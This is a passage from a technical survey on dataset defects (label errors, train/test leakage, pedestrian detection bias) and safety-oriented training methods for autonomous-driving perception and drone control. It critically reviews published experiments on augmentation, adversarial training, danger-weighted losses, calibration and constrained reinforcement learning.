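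Tests on artificial errors can overstate how well the tools work. *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (2023) used simulated errors for its main benchmark because KITTI, COCO and Pascal VOC contained too many real errors whose locations were unknown. When Penquitt and colleagues tried the method on real errors in KITTI, it found 25% of them, and only 21% of its suggestions were right. The simpler method of ranking a detector's unmatched boxes by confidence found 62%, and 57% of its suggestions were right, but it used a different detector.

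Video gives more evidence of labeling errors than single images do, since a car that vanishes for one frame and then returns probably has a missing label. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) presents a tool that combines evidence across frames. A manual search had found errors in 32 of 46 scenes from a public Lyft dataset, and the tool's top ten suggestions included an error in each of the 32. The researchers also examined a scene from a private dataset that had failed its audit. The scene was missing 24 tracks (each track is one object's labels over time), and the tool's top suggestions included 18 of them. The tool also found a motorcycle that the internal audit had missed, close to the vehicle.

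### Images and streets shared by training and test sets

Driving datasets come from video, so neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If a team randomly splits frames between the training and test sets, a model can do well on the test partly by memorising training frames. This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test data reaches the model during training.

Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, measured the effect of data leakage using Cirrus, a dataset of 6,285 images in seven sequences. They trained a detector on five sequences and tested it on the 1,790 images in the other two. They then copied test images into the training set, 10% at a time, and removed the same number of training images. They repeated each step ten times with different images.

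Mean average precision was 0.486 with no leakage, 0.595 with 10% of the test images leaked, and 0.835 with all of them leaked. The gain from leaking the first 10% is surprisingly large. If the detector had become perfect on those 179 images and stayed the same on the rest, a simple average would be only about 0.54, though this comparison is rough because average precision isn't exactly an average over images. The detector probably also improved on other test frames that resembled the leaked ones.

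The researchers then split KITTI's 7,481 labelled images, using the first 5,231 for training and the rest for testing. They compared each training image with each test image using a perceptual hash, a short code that changes little when an image changes little. The codes were identical for 851 pairs and nearly identical for about 27,000. Cirrus had no pairs with identical codes and only 47 with nearly identical ones. Some of the matching KITTI images are numbered thousands apart, such as 1453 and 5442, so taking the first 70% of the files does not keep similar scenes together.

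Babu and colleagues conclude that studies that use KITTI as a benchmark contain a systematic error. However, they split the labelled images themselves and did not examine KITTI's official test set, so their evidence supports this conclusion only for studies that split the images in a similar way.

They also propose testing for leakage by deliberately leaking 10% and then 20% of the test images into the training set. If the score rises by less than 5% at either step, they suspect that there was already a leak. KITTI's score rose by about 1%, but it started at 0.852, which left little room for improvement. An easy dataset with no leakage might behave the same way, so the count of matching images is better evidence.

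Two images that look different can also show the same place. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examined online mapping, in which a model uses a car's sensors to predict the lane markings, road edges and crossings around the car. In the nuScenes dataset, 85.5% of test samples were within five metres of a training sample, compared with 41.9% in Argoverse 2. The researchers retrained the models on new splits in which the training and test samples came from different streets, or from different cities or districts. The table gives mean average precision for MapTRv2, one of the strongest models.

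| Dataset | Original split | Different streets | Different cities or districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 72.7 | 26.2 | 21.4 |
| Argoverse 2 | 65.3 | 55.2 | 45.5 |

Another model, trained and tested on the original nuScenes split, correctly drew road edges and lane dividers that trucks and barriers hid from the cameras, presumably because it had memorised the streets. The leakage would also have misled a team about how to improve its model. Training on about four times as many nuScenes samples raised the score by up to 24.9 points on the original split, but by no more than 0.7 points when the test streets were different from the training streets.

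Whether shared streets in the training and test data are a defect depends on what the developers claim about the system. Both datasets separate the recordings by time, which keeps the same moving car from appearing in the same position in the training and test sets. That is reasonable for testing object detection. Developers of a campus shuttle that never leaves its route could also reasonably train and test it on the same roads, as long as the safety case covers only those roads and they test what happens when roadworks change them.

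Leakage is harder to trace when developers start from a model somebody else trained, because they may not know which images it was trained on. Abbaspour and colleagues mention membership inference, a technique for estimating from a model's behaviour whether a particular item was in its training data.

### Which pedestrians detectors miss

An average miss rate can be low even when a detector often misses one group of people. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) reported that the detectors of the time performed clearly worse on children. The detectors also missed women slightly more often than men, according to the summary in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024).

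*Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) later confirmed the result for children. All eight of the newer detectors it tested missed children significantly more often than adults. The average miss rate was 20.14% higher for children, which probably means percentage points, since the paper's tables give differences between miss rates. The average miss rates for men and women were similar, so the earlier gender difference did not reappear.

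The evidence on skin tone is mixed. *Bias Behind the Wheel* found similar average miss rates for people with light and dark skin. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* describes a study of two other detectors, Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN, that were more accurate for people with light skin. It also describes work in which older detectors were more likely to miss people with darker skin, especially at night. An average over day and night could hide such a difference, so an audit should report results by skin tone and brightness together.

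Children may be harder to detect because they are smaller. Suppose a detector can detect only people who appear at least 40 pixels tall. With the same camera as before, it finds a 1.7-metre adult from 30 metres away but a 1.1-metre child from only 19 metres. At 50 km/h, the car covers the 11-metre difference in about three quarters of a second, twice the time allowed for detection, tracking and control combined in the braking example. If size is the main cause, a sharper camera or a lower speed near schools may help more than extra pictures of children. A team could test whether it is by comparing detection rates for adults and children who appear equally tall in the image.

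An audit can compare only the groups that somebody has labelled. The 2025 relabelling of KITTI defined a pedestrian as someone standing, walking or running, so a person in a wheelchair would probably be labelled as sitting and left out of the results. Aviation data can also have gaps, as in the collision avoidance records of Christensen and colleagues.

### Analysing the dataset for hazards

An audit finds defects in an existing dataset. Abbaspour and colleagues try to anticipate defects by applying hazard analysis to the dataset and the process that produces it. With HAZOP, analysts might apply the guide words "no", "less" and "wrong" to the contents of a pedestrian dataset and identify possible defects such as no pedestrians at night, too few close obstacles, and wrong bounding boxes. They might use a fault tree to trace an undetected pedestrian to causes in the data, and they can apply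 FMEA and STPA to data collection and labelling.

The paper follows a dataset through requirements, design, implementation, testing and maintenance. The table below applies these stages to a pedestrian dataset, using faults and checks from the paper and some that follow from the audits above.

| Step | Possible fault | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Hardly any night driving | Count scenes for each condition in the operating domain | Conditions that nobody listed |
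| Manual annotation | No box around a half-hidden person | Ask other people to relabel a random sample | People whom both groups overlook |
| Automatic labelling | The labelling model always misses the same kind of person | Compare with another model and have people review both | People whom both models miss, if reviewers look only at disagreements |
| Synthetic data | Simulated shadows differ from real ones | Compare detector results on real and simulated shadows | Differences in conditions with no real images |
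| Curation | Frames from one drive end up in both training and test sets | Split by drive and place, then search for similar images | The same street filmed in the opposite direction |
| Compression | Distant people become blurred | Compare models trained on original and compressed images | Losses in rare cases that the average hides |
| Maintenance | New labelling rules apply only to new images | Record versions and relabel some old images | Changes that nobody recorded |
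| Any step | Somebody tampers with images or labels | Restrict access and compare files with signed copies | Tampering before the first signed copy |

Automatic labelling deserves particular attention because it can repeat one mistake across millions of frames. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a pipeline in which general-purpose image models check the labels for errors. They cite a result in which such models cut manual work on object outlines by about a third, with nearly the same accuracy. But two models trained on similar data may both miss a person lying in the road, and their agreement would then make the faulty label seem correct. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of frames where the models agree.

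Unlike ordinary errors, deliberate tampering can be designed to evade the usual checks. Someone with access to the labels might remove bounding boxes only from people carrying a certain kind of bag. This would barely affect the overall error rate, so a small random sample could easily miss it. Signed copies show whether a file has changed since it was signed, but not whether someone had already tampered with it. Sending some images to a second labelling company, without telling either company which ones, would help detect this earlier tampering.

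The requirements in the paper's worked case study are less convincing than the general approach. One requires annotated pedestrians whose occlusion (the hidden share of the person) does not exceed 70%. In the tests, a pedestrian who is 70.0% hidden passes and one who is 70.1% hidden fails, a difference too small for any labeller to judge. The limit also rules out difficult examples without requiring any. A dataset in which every pedestrian is fully visible would pass, while adding someone who is 80% hidden would count as a failure, even though a hazard analysis might show that such examples are needed. Requiring a minimum number of pedestrians in each band of occlusion would be more useful.

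Another test in the case study rejects a dataset of 11,000 images because only 9,500 have annotations. This test catches images that never reached the labellers, but it would miss an image with one labelled pedestrian and three unlabelled ones, and partial labelling of this kind was the main kind of defect in the audits.

### What engineers report

Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten people for 60 to 90 minutes each. The interviewees included developers, a requirements engineer, a functional safety manager and two academic researchers. The participating companies worked on cars, telecommunications, industrial cameras and connected devices. The researchers asked how people chose training data, how that choice affected safety, and how they specified the monitors that check a model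 in service. They grouped the answers into 17 challenges.

Six of the ten interviewees said that requirements for variety in the data or criteria for its completeness were missing. One recalled a requirement and questioned its meaning: "we shall collect data under varying weather conditions. What does that mean?" Another cited a requirement that images must contain a road, which didn't specify the kind of road. Four said they lacked guidelines for selecting data, and the paper describes teams relying on unwritten habits. Five found that the safety standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance for developing learned models. Newer documents such as ISO/PAS 8800 deal with data directly, so that complaint may be partly out of date.

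Three interviewees said the operating domain was unclear. One of the paper's themes is that the domain sometimes depends on which data are available. For example, a team might exclude snow because it has no images of snowy roads.

Habibullah and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, held seven group interviews with 19 experts from five companies about which requirements engineering topics mattered for driving perception and what difficulties people met. The experts included a system architect, a product owner, data annotation specialists and a system safety engineer. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) used group interviews and a workshop in the Swedish car industry to study data, annotation, relations with suppliers and how a learned model could become part of a safety case. Habibullah and colleagues refer to a companion analysis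 of the same themes, so the two papers may not be independent evidence. Group interviews can bring out disagreements between roles, but some people may not want to describe their own mistakes in front of colleagues.

*RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Knauss and Horkoff, 2025) identifies five difficulties with annotation requirements for driving: ambiguity, complicated edge cases, changing requirements, inconsistencies and limited resources. It traces how a flaw in a requirement can affect the annotators' work, then the labels, and finally the model. For example, if the instructions don't say whether to box the visible part of a half-hidden person or the whole body, two careful annotators may draw different boxes. The paper bases these links on practitioners' accounts, so it does not show how often they occur or how much they reduce performance.

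### Who notices leakage

*Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with ten engineers at one carmaker. Two designed systems, six prepared data or built and tested models, and two verified finished systems. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes and covered what the engineers understood by data leakage, whether they had encountered it, and how they detected and prevented it.

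All six in the middle group had encountered leakage, some of them only in academic or personal projects. The usual cause was a careless split of the data. One engineer had pooled images from several vehicles and divided them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation. Another found recordings of the same location from opposite directions, which an image comparison would not match. One participant had leaked images on purpose in a pilot study because there was too little data, and said that nobody released the model.

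Neither the designers nor the verification engineers could recall an example from their own work. They tended to ask whether the test data covered enough scenarios, while the people who built models thought about overlap between the training and test data. This is worrying because AMLAS relies on verifiers to keep their data separate from development. A verifier who looks only at coverage might accept a test set that includes every kind of weather but comes from the same streets as the training data.

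To find leaks, several engineers compared images automatically or grouped them by GPS position, but two said they became suspicious when a result looked too good. Such suspicion catches only large leaks in tests where people expect a poor score. A team could easily mistake the gain from the first 10% of leaked images in the Cirrus experiment for progress. Researchers had published results on the original nuScenes split for years without finding them suspiciously good.

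Babu and colleagues suggest that the company's safeguards work, because the leaks that interviewees described were found long before production. But engineers can describe only the leaks they noticed. Interviews with ten people at one company, some of them a year or two into their current role, can't show how many leaks went unnoticed. Several of the researchers also work for a carmaker, Volvo Cars, which may have made honest answers easier or harder to get.

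### Connecting the defects to causes and harm

The audits and interviews are consistent with the idea that pedestrians go unlabelled because nobody wrote down which ones to label, but none of these studies tested it. The large audits examined public datasets, while the interviewees mostly described private ones, and none of the studies measured a team's labels and also asked that team about its instructions. To test the link, researchers could audit several companies' data and see whether those with precise annotation rules had fewer unlabelled pedestrians.

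Many of the labels missing from KITTI were for small people or people in regions that the labellers deliberately ignored. An auditor who sees only the images, and not the labelling instructions, can't tell these intended omissions from mistakes. For a safety case, the difference affects the remedy, because better training for labellers won't help if they followed instructions that were wrong.

Neither kind of study measures how much a defect increases the risk of harm. An unlabelled pedestrian among thousands in the training data may make no difference to the model, and the tracker may compensate for a missed detection. The fall in mapping performance on nuScenes is large, but a car that also carries a stored map might drive much as before. To measure the effect of missing labels, a team could train one model on the original labels and another on corrected ones, then test both on carefully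 relabelled verification data and count safety failures, such as missing a pedestrian within braking distance for too many frames in a row.

Until a team has done this, it can still use an audit to support a claim about the data, as long as it reports how many objects the auditors checked, how they chose the images, and which objects they left out. The number checked matters even when the auditors find no errors. If they check 300 randomly chosen pedestrians and all of them have labels, about 1% of the pedestrians in the data could still be unlabeled.

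## Experiments on safety-oriented training

Training is safety-oriented when developers choose the data, loss, constraint or procedure to meet a safety requirement. They can test such a choice by training some models with it and some without, keeping everything else the same, and comparing how often each group makes dangerous errors. They need several models in each group because training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two runs of the same program produce different models.

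### Adding bad weather to the training data

With augmentation, developers add altered copies of training images and keep the original labels. If t is a randomly chosen alteration, such as added fog, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over images and alterations:

E[ L(h(t(x); θ), y) ]

The label y stays the same because fog doesn't change the pedestrian's position, so the detector must learn to locate the pedestrian from whatever is still visible.

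In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) measured the problem that augmentation addresses. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large driving dataset, and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes from another dataset, ACDC. Mean average precision fell by 50% to 63% at night, 19% to 35% in rain, 16% to 24% in snow and at most 3% in fog.

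The fog result looks too good because YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five detectors in clear weather, scored higher for buses in fog than in clear weather, and fog is unlikely to make buses easier to find. The fog images contained only 23 buses, and the two datasets differ in more than their weather. The night images contained 22 trucks, and each of the three YOLO detectors found five of them, yet trucks make up a quarter of the night score.

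Gurbindo, Brando and colleagues (2025), in *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix*, tested augmentation itself. They altered clear images with an image generator that follows written instructions, such as a request for dense fog. They trained detectors on either clear images only or a mixture of clear and altered images, keeping the total number of images the same. They ran the experiment once with images from a driving simulator and once with real images from BDD100K, and tested the detectors from the second run on real bad-weather images from ACDC. The table shows the change in mean average precision (on a scale from 0 to 1) for two of the three detectors.

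| Detector | Condition | Change in simulation | Change on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Fog | +0.146 | +0.020 |
| Faster R-CNN | Night | +0.161 | +0.068 |
| Faster R-CNN | Rain | +0.008 | +0.027 |
| Faster R-CNN | Clear | −0.043 | +0.093 |
| YOLOv10 (medium) | Fog | +0.098 | +0.001 |
| YOLOv10 (medium) | Night | +0.121 | −0.013 |
| YOLOv10 (medium) | Rain | +0.055 | −0.010 |
| YOLOv10 (medium) | Clear | +0.014 | −0.003 |

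In simulation, augmentation helped a lot in fog and at night. On real images, it helped Faster R-CNN modestly but didn't help YOLO, whose average precision for pedestrians at night fell from 0.222 to 0.173. Faster R-CNN's largest real gain was in clear weather, even though augmentation had halved the number of clear images in its training set. Resistance to bad weather can't easily explain that gain. Perhaps the extra variety helped a detector that had trained for only ten epochs (passes through the data). The published margins of error come from resampling the test images, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

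Generated images can also introduce label errors. The generator sometimes erased objects, leaving labelled boxes empty, so people checked the images by hand and rejected about 30% of the real images with added fog. They also removed images that looked too extreme, which may have excluded some of the conditions in which the detector most needed training.

Developers can augment data with sensor faults in the same way, for example by blanking part of an image or dropping laser returns. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classifies such faults and provides a toolkit for injecting them. Before claiming that training on injected faults improves safety, a team would still have to test the detector with real faulty sensors, such as a camera with a cracked lens.

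### Adversarial training

Random fog may never show a detector its worst weakness. Adversarial training searches for that weakness at every step by solving two nested problems:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(h(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The inner problem is to find the small change δ to an image that raises the model's loss the most, and the outer problem is to adjust the model to keep that loss low. The limit ε on the size of δ is often 8/255, so no pixel value may change by more than 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Programs usually solve the inner problem approximately, by repeatedly changing every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. With 20 of these steps per image, training takes roughly 20 times as much computation as standard training.

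Training image classifiers to resist attacks also usually reduces their accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 published classifiers designed to resist attacks with ordinary ones. For the 30 that classify ImageNet photographs, accuracy on unaltered images averaged 8.5 percentage points below that of ordinary models with the same architecture. Under attack, the robust models still classified only 46.7% of images correctly on average. Different teams trained the models in different ways, so some of the accuracy gap may have other causes. However, of the 184 robust models with a comparable ordinary model, only two were more accurate than their counterpart, both by less than half a percentage point.

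For a car, 8.5 points would be a large loss to accept in exchange for protection against an attack that may never come. The protection is also narrow. *AdROD* (2026) took driving detectors trained on images with solid patches over part of an object and tested them against semi-transparent masks. The detector trained on patched stop signs, the class under attack, performed better than one trained on patched people, and the paper concludes that robustness declines when an attack differs from those in training. *SABER* (2025) reports that a driving detector with some adversarial training still lost much of its accuracy when researchers placed a specially designed object in the scene. However, that defence was weak, because altered images made up only 10% of the data and the extra training lasted only two epochs.

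In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) try to make protection less dependent on which attack is used. They build most of the detector from layers that cannot amplify a change in their input, so a small change to the image has a limited effect on the class scores. The part of the network that places the boxes has no such limit. Against attacks not used in training, their detector with adversarial training scored up to 15 points higher in mean average precision than an ordinary detector that also had adversarial training. The 15-point gain was the largest among several attacks.

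Neither kind of protection addresses fog directly. Developers can cite adversarial training in a safety case as protection against deliberate tampering, but to address weather hazards they need results obtained in those weather conditions.

### Losses that weight errors by danger

An ordinary loss treats a missed pedestrian in front of the car like one at the far end of the street. Developers can instead multiply each error ℓᵢ by a weight wᵢ that reflects its danger, and minimise Σwᵢℓᵢ. Suppose two detectors face 100 near pedestrians and 900 distant ones:

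| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Near pedestrians missed | 10 | 4 |
| Distant pedestrians missed | 40 | 66 |
| Loss if all misses count equally | 50 | 70 |
| Loss if a near miss counts five times | 90 | 86 |

A is better with equal weights, but B is better once the weight exceeds 26/6, or about 4.3. The team therefore needs a reason for choosing a weight of five over three. That reason should come from the hazard analysis, for instance from the speed at which the car would hit a near pedestrian it detected late.

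Failing to detect a vehicle even briefly can be dangerous. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), a car's perception system lost the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds during highway driving, and the car crashed in 27.3% of runs. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average.

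Among earlier attempts, Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, modified the focal loss, which gives less weight to objects that a detector already finds easily:

loss = −α(1 − p)^(γ − κ) log p

Here p is the detector's confidence that a pedestrian is present, α is a constant and γ is 2. The danger score κ, from 0 to 1, depends on the person's distance and the earliest possible time of a collision. For pedestrians with the highest danger score, the loss is 1/(1 − p) times its usual value. This factor is 10 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 1.1 at a confidence of 0.1, so the formula raises the loss by the smallest proportion for the people the detector is missing.

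The validation data had 159 pedestrians in the critical zone. With the new loss, one detector found 144 of them instead of 140, and another found 151 instead of 146, with almost no change in overall average precision. Setting γ to 1 for every pedestrian brought the first detector to 143, so the danger scores accounted for one of its four extra detections. The same change made the second detector much worse, which suggests that the scores mattered for that detector. Differences of four or five people are too small to settle whether the new loss helps.

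Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, provide stronger evidence, because they measured collisions and trained each version ten times. Their loss concerns where the detector places a box. It gives each point of a real object a weight:

w = (distance from the car to the object's centre / distance from the car to the point)^α

If a lorry ahead extends from 10 to 20 metres away and α is 4, its near end counts (20/10)⁴ = 16 times as much as its far end. The detector is therefore penalised more for placing the lorry too far away than too close.

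Adding this loss to SparseDrive, a model that detects objects and plans the car's path, reduced collisions on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives. The average collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.086% with α at 2 and to 0.078% with α at 4. Other results worsened slightly. The overall detection score fell from 52.43 to 51.46, tracking declined, and planned paths were on average one centimetre further from those of human drivers.

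The paper attributes the fall in collisions to the emphasis on the near side of objects, but the baseline had no overlap loss at all. Most of the fall came with the step to α = 2, so much of it might be due to the overlap loss itself. Testing α = 0, which gives an ordinary overlap loss, would have separated the two effects. The paper also doesn't report how much results varied across the ten runs. The total difference is 0.033 percentage points, or one collision in about 3,000 plans. If single runs typically varied by 0.02 points, ten runs of each version would make that difference clear, but if they varied by 0.06, it could easily be chance. The drives were also recordings, so other road users could not react to what the car planned.

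*A Physics-Informed Collision Learning Framework for Collaborative Robot Motion Generation* (2026) shows how to separate the effect of a better loss from that of better data. Its models estimate the distance between a robot arm and nearby objects, and the dangerous error is to predict a gap where there is contact. Retraining an existing model on more examples close to contact reduced its rate of such errors to 16.47%, which isolates the effect of the data. A new model with an extra penalty for false gaps then did better in the same number of epochs, but it also had a different design, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty as well.

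A loss weight can also fail to reflect how harmful an error is. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) multiplies the squared error in a pedestrian's predicted position by a penalty once the error passes a threshold. A two-metre error then adds the same amount to the loss whether the model wrongly puts the person on the pavement or in the road. For drones, *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2026) divides the loss by the cube of the time to collision, so an error one second before a collision counts 1,000 times as much as the same error ten seconds before. The researchers chose the cube because it performed best, not because of a judgement about harm.

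### Training for calibrated confidence

A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of boxes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. This matters when later components use the confidence to decide whether to brake or to trust the radar instead. Developers can add a penalty for miscalibration to the training loss, or rescale the scores afterwards on data that they kept out of training. Both approaches need a measure, usually the expected calibration error. Testers sort N detections into bins Bₘ by confidence and compare accuracy with average confidence in each:

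ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/N) |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Results from Mahin and colleagues, who measured calibration but did not train for it, suggest that calibration is a poor training target on its own. At night, YOLO11m lost 54% of its mean average precision while its calibration error improved from 0.021 to 0.014. The formula for calibration error includes only the boxes that the detector reports. If a detector reports ten boxes with a confidence of 0.9 in a scene with 100 people, and nine of the boxes are correct, its calibration error is zero even though it missed 91 people.

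The calibration error also depends on how many low-confidence detections the testers include. Suppose 900 of 1,000 boxes have a confidence of 0.01 and are all wrong, while the confidence of the other 100 is off by 0.2. The calibration error is only about 0.03, even though every box the car would act on is badly miscalibrated. Developers who train for calibration should therefore report the error for boxes above the car's confidence threshold in each weather condition, along with the share of people missed.

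Calibration may also worsen when conditions change. The calibration error for DETR, another of the five detectors, rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night. Faster R-CNN kept more of its accuracy in bad weather than any other detector in the study, but its confidence scores were much less reliable than those of the YOLO models.

### Randomised simulation

Control policies often train in simulators, which never match reality exactly. With domain randomisation, developers draw the simulator's settings ξ, such as wind, friction and sensor delay, at random for each attempt. The policy π then maximises its expected reward over all of them:

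max over π of E over ξ of E[ Σₜ γᵗrₜ | π, ξ ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. A policy that has to fly drones of many weights in many winds can't rely on the quirks of one simulated drone, and the real drone may resemble one of the simulated variations.

Senczyszyn and colleagues trained their forest drone with randomisation, and it still failed more often as the wind grew stronger. They had no comparison drone trained without it, so the experiment doesn't measure how much randomisation helped. The formula also suggests that a policy can earn a high reward while failing in rare conditions. If strong wind occurs in 1% of simulated flights, a policy that always crashes in strong wind loses only about 1% of its possible reward, and it may gain more than that by flying faster in calm air. Developers can sample dangerous conditions more often,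 but they can vary only what the simulator models. To measure the benefit of randomisation, they would need to train several policies with it and several without, then fly all of them on the real machine.

### Limits on expected cost

After their hazard analysis, Senczyszyn and colleagues proposed a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. Someone then has to guess how large the penalty should be. In constrained reinforcement learning, developers instead state a limit. They define a cost cₜ for unsafe behaviour alongside the reward, and training solves

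maximise R(π) = E[Σγᵗrₜ] subject to C(π) = E[Σγᵗcₜ] ≤ d

The Lagrangian form turns the limit into a price λ:

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

Training alternates between improving the policy under the current penalty weight λ and adjusting λ. If the policy's cost exceeds the limit d, λ rises and unsafe behaviour is penalised more heavily. If the cost is below d, λ falls, possibly to zero.

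Senczyszyn and colleagues describe such methods as bounding the probability of a violation. This description is correct if a flight costs 1 when it contains any violation and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. For other costs, the limit applies only to the average, which can hide rare disasters. Suppose the limit is an average cost of 0.1 per flight. One policy passes slightly too close to a tree in 10% of flights, at a cost of 1 each time. Another hits a person in one flight in 1,000, at a cost of 100. Both average 0.1, so both meet the limit, and training will produce whichever policy delivers more parcels.

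Limiting the average cost to 0.1 does give some protection. If costs are never negative, the probability of a flight that costs 100 or more can't exceed 0.1/100, or one in 1,000. Developers who find that too high can limit the probability of severe events directly, or limit the average cost of the worst 1% of flights. That average is 1 for the first policy and 10 for the second, so a limit of 1 would rule out the second policy, which hits people.

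A poorly defined cost can make the constraint favour crashing. If the drone incurs a cost of 1 for every time step spent too close to a tree, hovering there for 20 steps costs 20, but a crash that ends the flight after one step costs 1. Even with a sensible cost, the limit applies to average behaviour in the simulator, and training can meet it only approximately because it estimates C(π) from a finite number of flights.

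### Shielding during training

A penalty for unsafe behaviour increases only after unsafe behaviour has happened. Such behaviour is acceptable in a simulator but may destroy a real drone. A shield instead checks each action before the machine carries it out and replaces any that its model of the world predicts to be unsafe.

Suppose a drone flies towards a tree at 3 m/s and can slow down at 5 m/s². It needs v²/2a = 0.9 metres to stop, so to stay 0.25 metres clear, the shield must start braking 1.15 metres from the tree. The learner can safely try any action further out than that. However, if the shield's model omits a 0.1-second delay, the drone covers another 0.3 metres before it slows, so it needs 1.2 metres to stop and hits the tree. Senczyszyn and colleagues make a similar but more general point that shields work for known hazards but work poorly for behaviour their designers did not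 anticipate.

Shielding also changes what the policy learns. If the learner isn't penalized when the shield intervenes, it may fly straight at trees and rely on the shield to steer away. It could look safe in training and then crash on its first flight without the shield. Developers therefore have to decide whether the shield will stay on in service. If it will, it becomes a safety component with its own requirements. If it won't, they should penalize the learner for every intervention and test the policy without the shield. In either case, they should log the number of interventions, because a record of zero collisions doesn't show whether the policy or the shield prevented them.

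### From artificial corruptions to real conditions

Most robustness experiments use artificial fog and noise because real examples are scarce. How well their results apply to real conditions depends partly on the condition. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of many segmentation models, which label every pixel, on 15 artificial corruptions and on real bad weather and night scenes from the ACDC dataset. The correlation between average artificial and real scores was 0.759. It was 0.867 for snow alone, but 0.349 for fog and 0.270 between artificial brightness and real night.

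The study concludes that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, though not for every type. Even this qualified conclusion is generous for a safety case, because a correlation of 0.349 means that scores in artificial fog account for only 12% of the variation in real fog scores. The comparison with night was unlikely to work well, since the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter. The study also compares different models, and better models may do better on everything, which would produce a correlation even if training on artificial fog did not improve performance in real fog.

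Evidence on training methods is mixed. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100,000 models trained with 26 methods in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. A method that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with others, and simple augmentations did best overall on both synthetic and real datasets. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that extra training on an equal mixture of generated and original photographs improved a classifier on a real dataset with a different distribution, without significantly reducing its performance on the original one. These results support augmentation as a default choice, but they come largely from classification, where the model doesn't have to locate objects.

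*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) gives a counterexample. On artificial corruptions, networks trained to copy another network's attention patterns scored 70.7% to 71.2%, below a network trained from scratch (72.2%) and a fine-tuned one (75.5%). The order was different on natural shifts. The paper rightly offers no explanation for this difference, because there was only one run each of the scratch and fine-tuned networks.

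For driving detectors, the results of Gurbindo and colleagues are the most direct warning against testing only in simulation. YOLO's clear success in simulated fog and at night did not carry over to the road. Combinations of shifts also need separate tests, because Jeon and colleagues found that several shifts at once usually harm performance more than one. A gain in artificial fog is a good reason to collect real foggy images, including some taken at night, and repeat the test.

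### Models that differ only in their random seed

A random seed is the number that determines the random choices in training. Changing it can produce a model with the same test score but different failures. Suppose two detectors each miss 50 of 1,000 pedestrians. If they miss the same 50, it doesn't matter which one is used. If their errors are independent, their results will differ on about 95 pedestrians. Even with equal totals, the first might miss 4 of the 20 half-hidden pedestrians in the test set and the second 12. The second would then be far more dangerous in a town where many parked vans partly hide pedestrians.

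Many sets of parameters can achieve the same test score, so the score doesn't determine which model training will produce. Models with equal scores may therefore behave differently in service, especially in conditions that were rare in the test. Developers can check for this by training several models with different random seeds and comparing their misses in each difficult condition. They can also run the models on unlabelled recordings from the road and count disagreements. Frequent disagreement shows that the choice of seed matters, but agreement is less informative because the models may all have learned the same mistake from the same data.

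This limits what can be concluded from an average over runs. The ten SparseDrive models trained with the new loss had an average collision rate of 0.078%, but a manufacturer would install only one of them, and that one might have a higher collision rate than the average model trained without the loss. The average is evidence about the training method, so the safety case also needs results for the installed model, and new results whenever the team retrains it, even if only the seed has changed.

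### What the development log must record

In AMLAS, the development log supports the claims that the type of model, its parameters and the development process are appropriate for the safety requirements. Paterson and colleagues ask developers to record the reason for each choice and any improvement they observed during training. In their stop-sign example, the team started from a network that was part of an autonomous truck's perception system, because the team believed that cars and trucks meet similar scenes. The log would contain evidence, rather than just this belief, if the team had also trained from a general-purpose network and compared the two on images from the car. The log should also record what the truck network was trained on, in case those images came from the streets in the test set.

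The table shows what a log might contain if a team decides to give near pedestrians more weight in the loss.

| What to record | Example | What a gap in the log could hide |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard and requirement | The car brakes too late for a near pedestrian | A technique that the team chose because it was popular |
| The setting and its reason, dated before the results | A weight of five, from estimated injuries | A weight that the team chose to favour one model |
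| The baseline | A weight of one, with the same data, epochs and tuning effort | A gain from longer training |
| Every run and its seed | Ten runs with each weight, including failures | One lucky run |
| Results for each condition and type of error | Near and distant misses and false alarms, by day and night | Worse performance for somebody else |
| Versions of the data, code and model | The exact model that goes into the car | Results from a different model |

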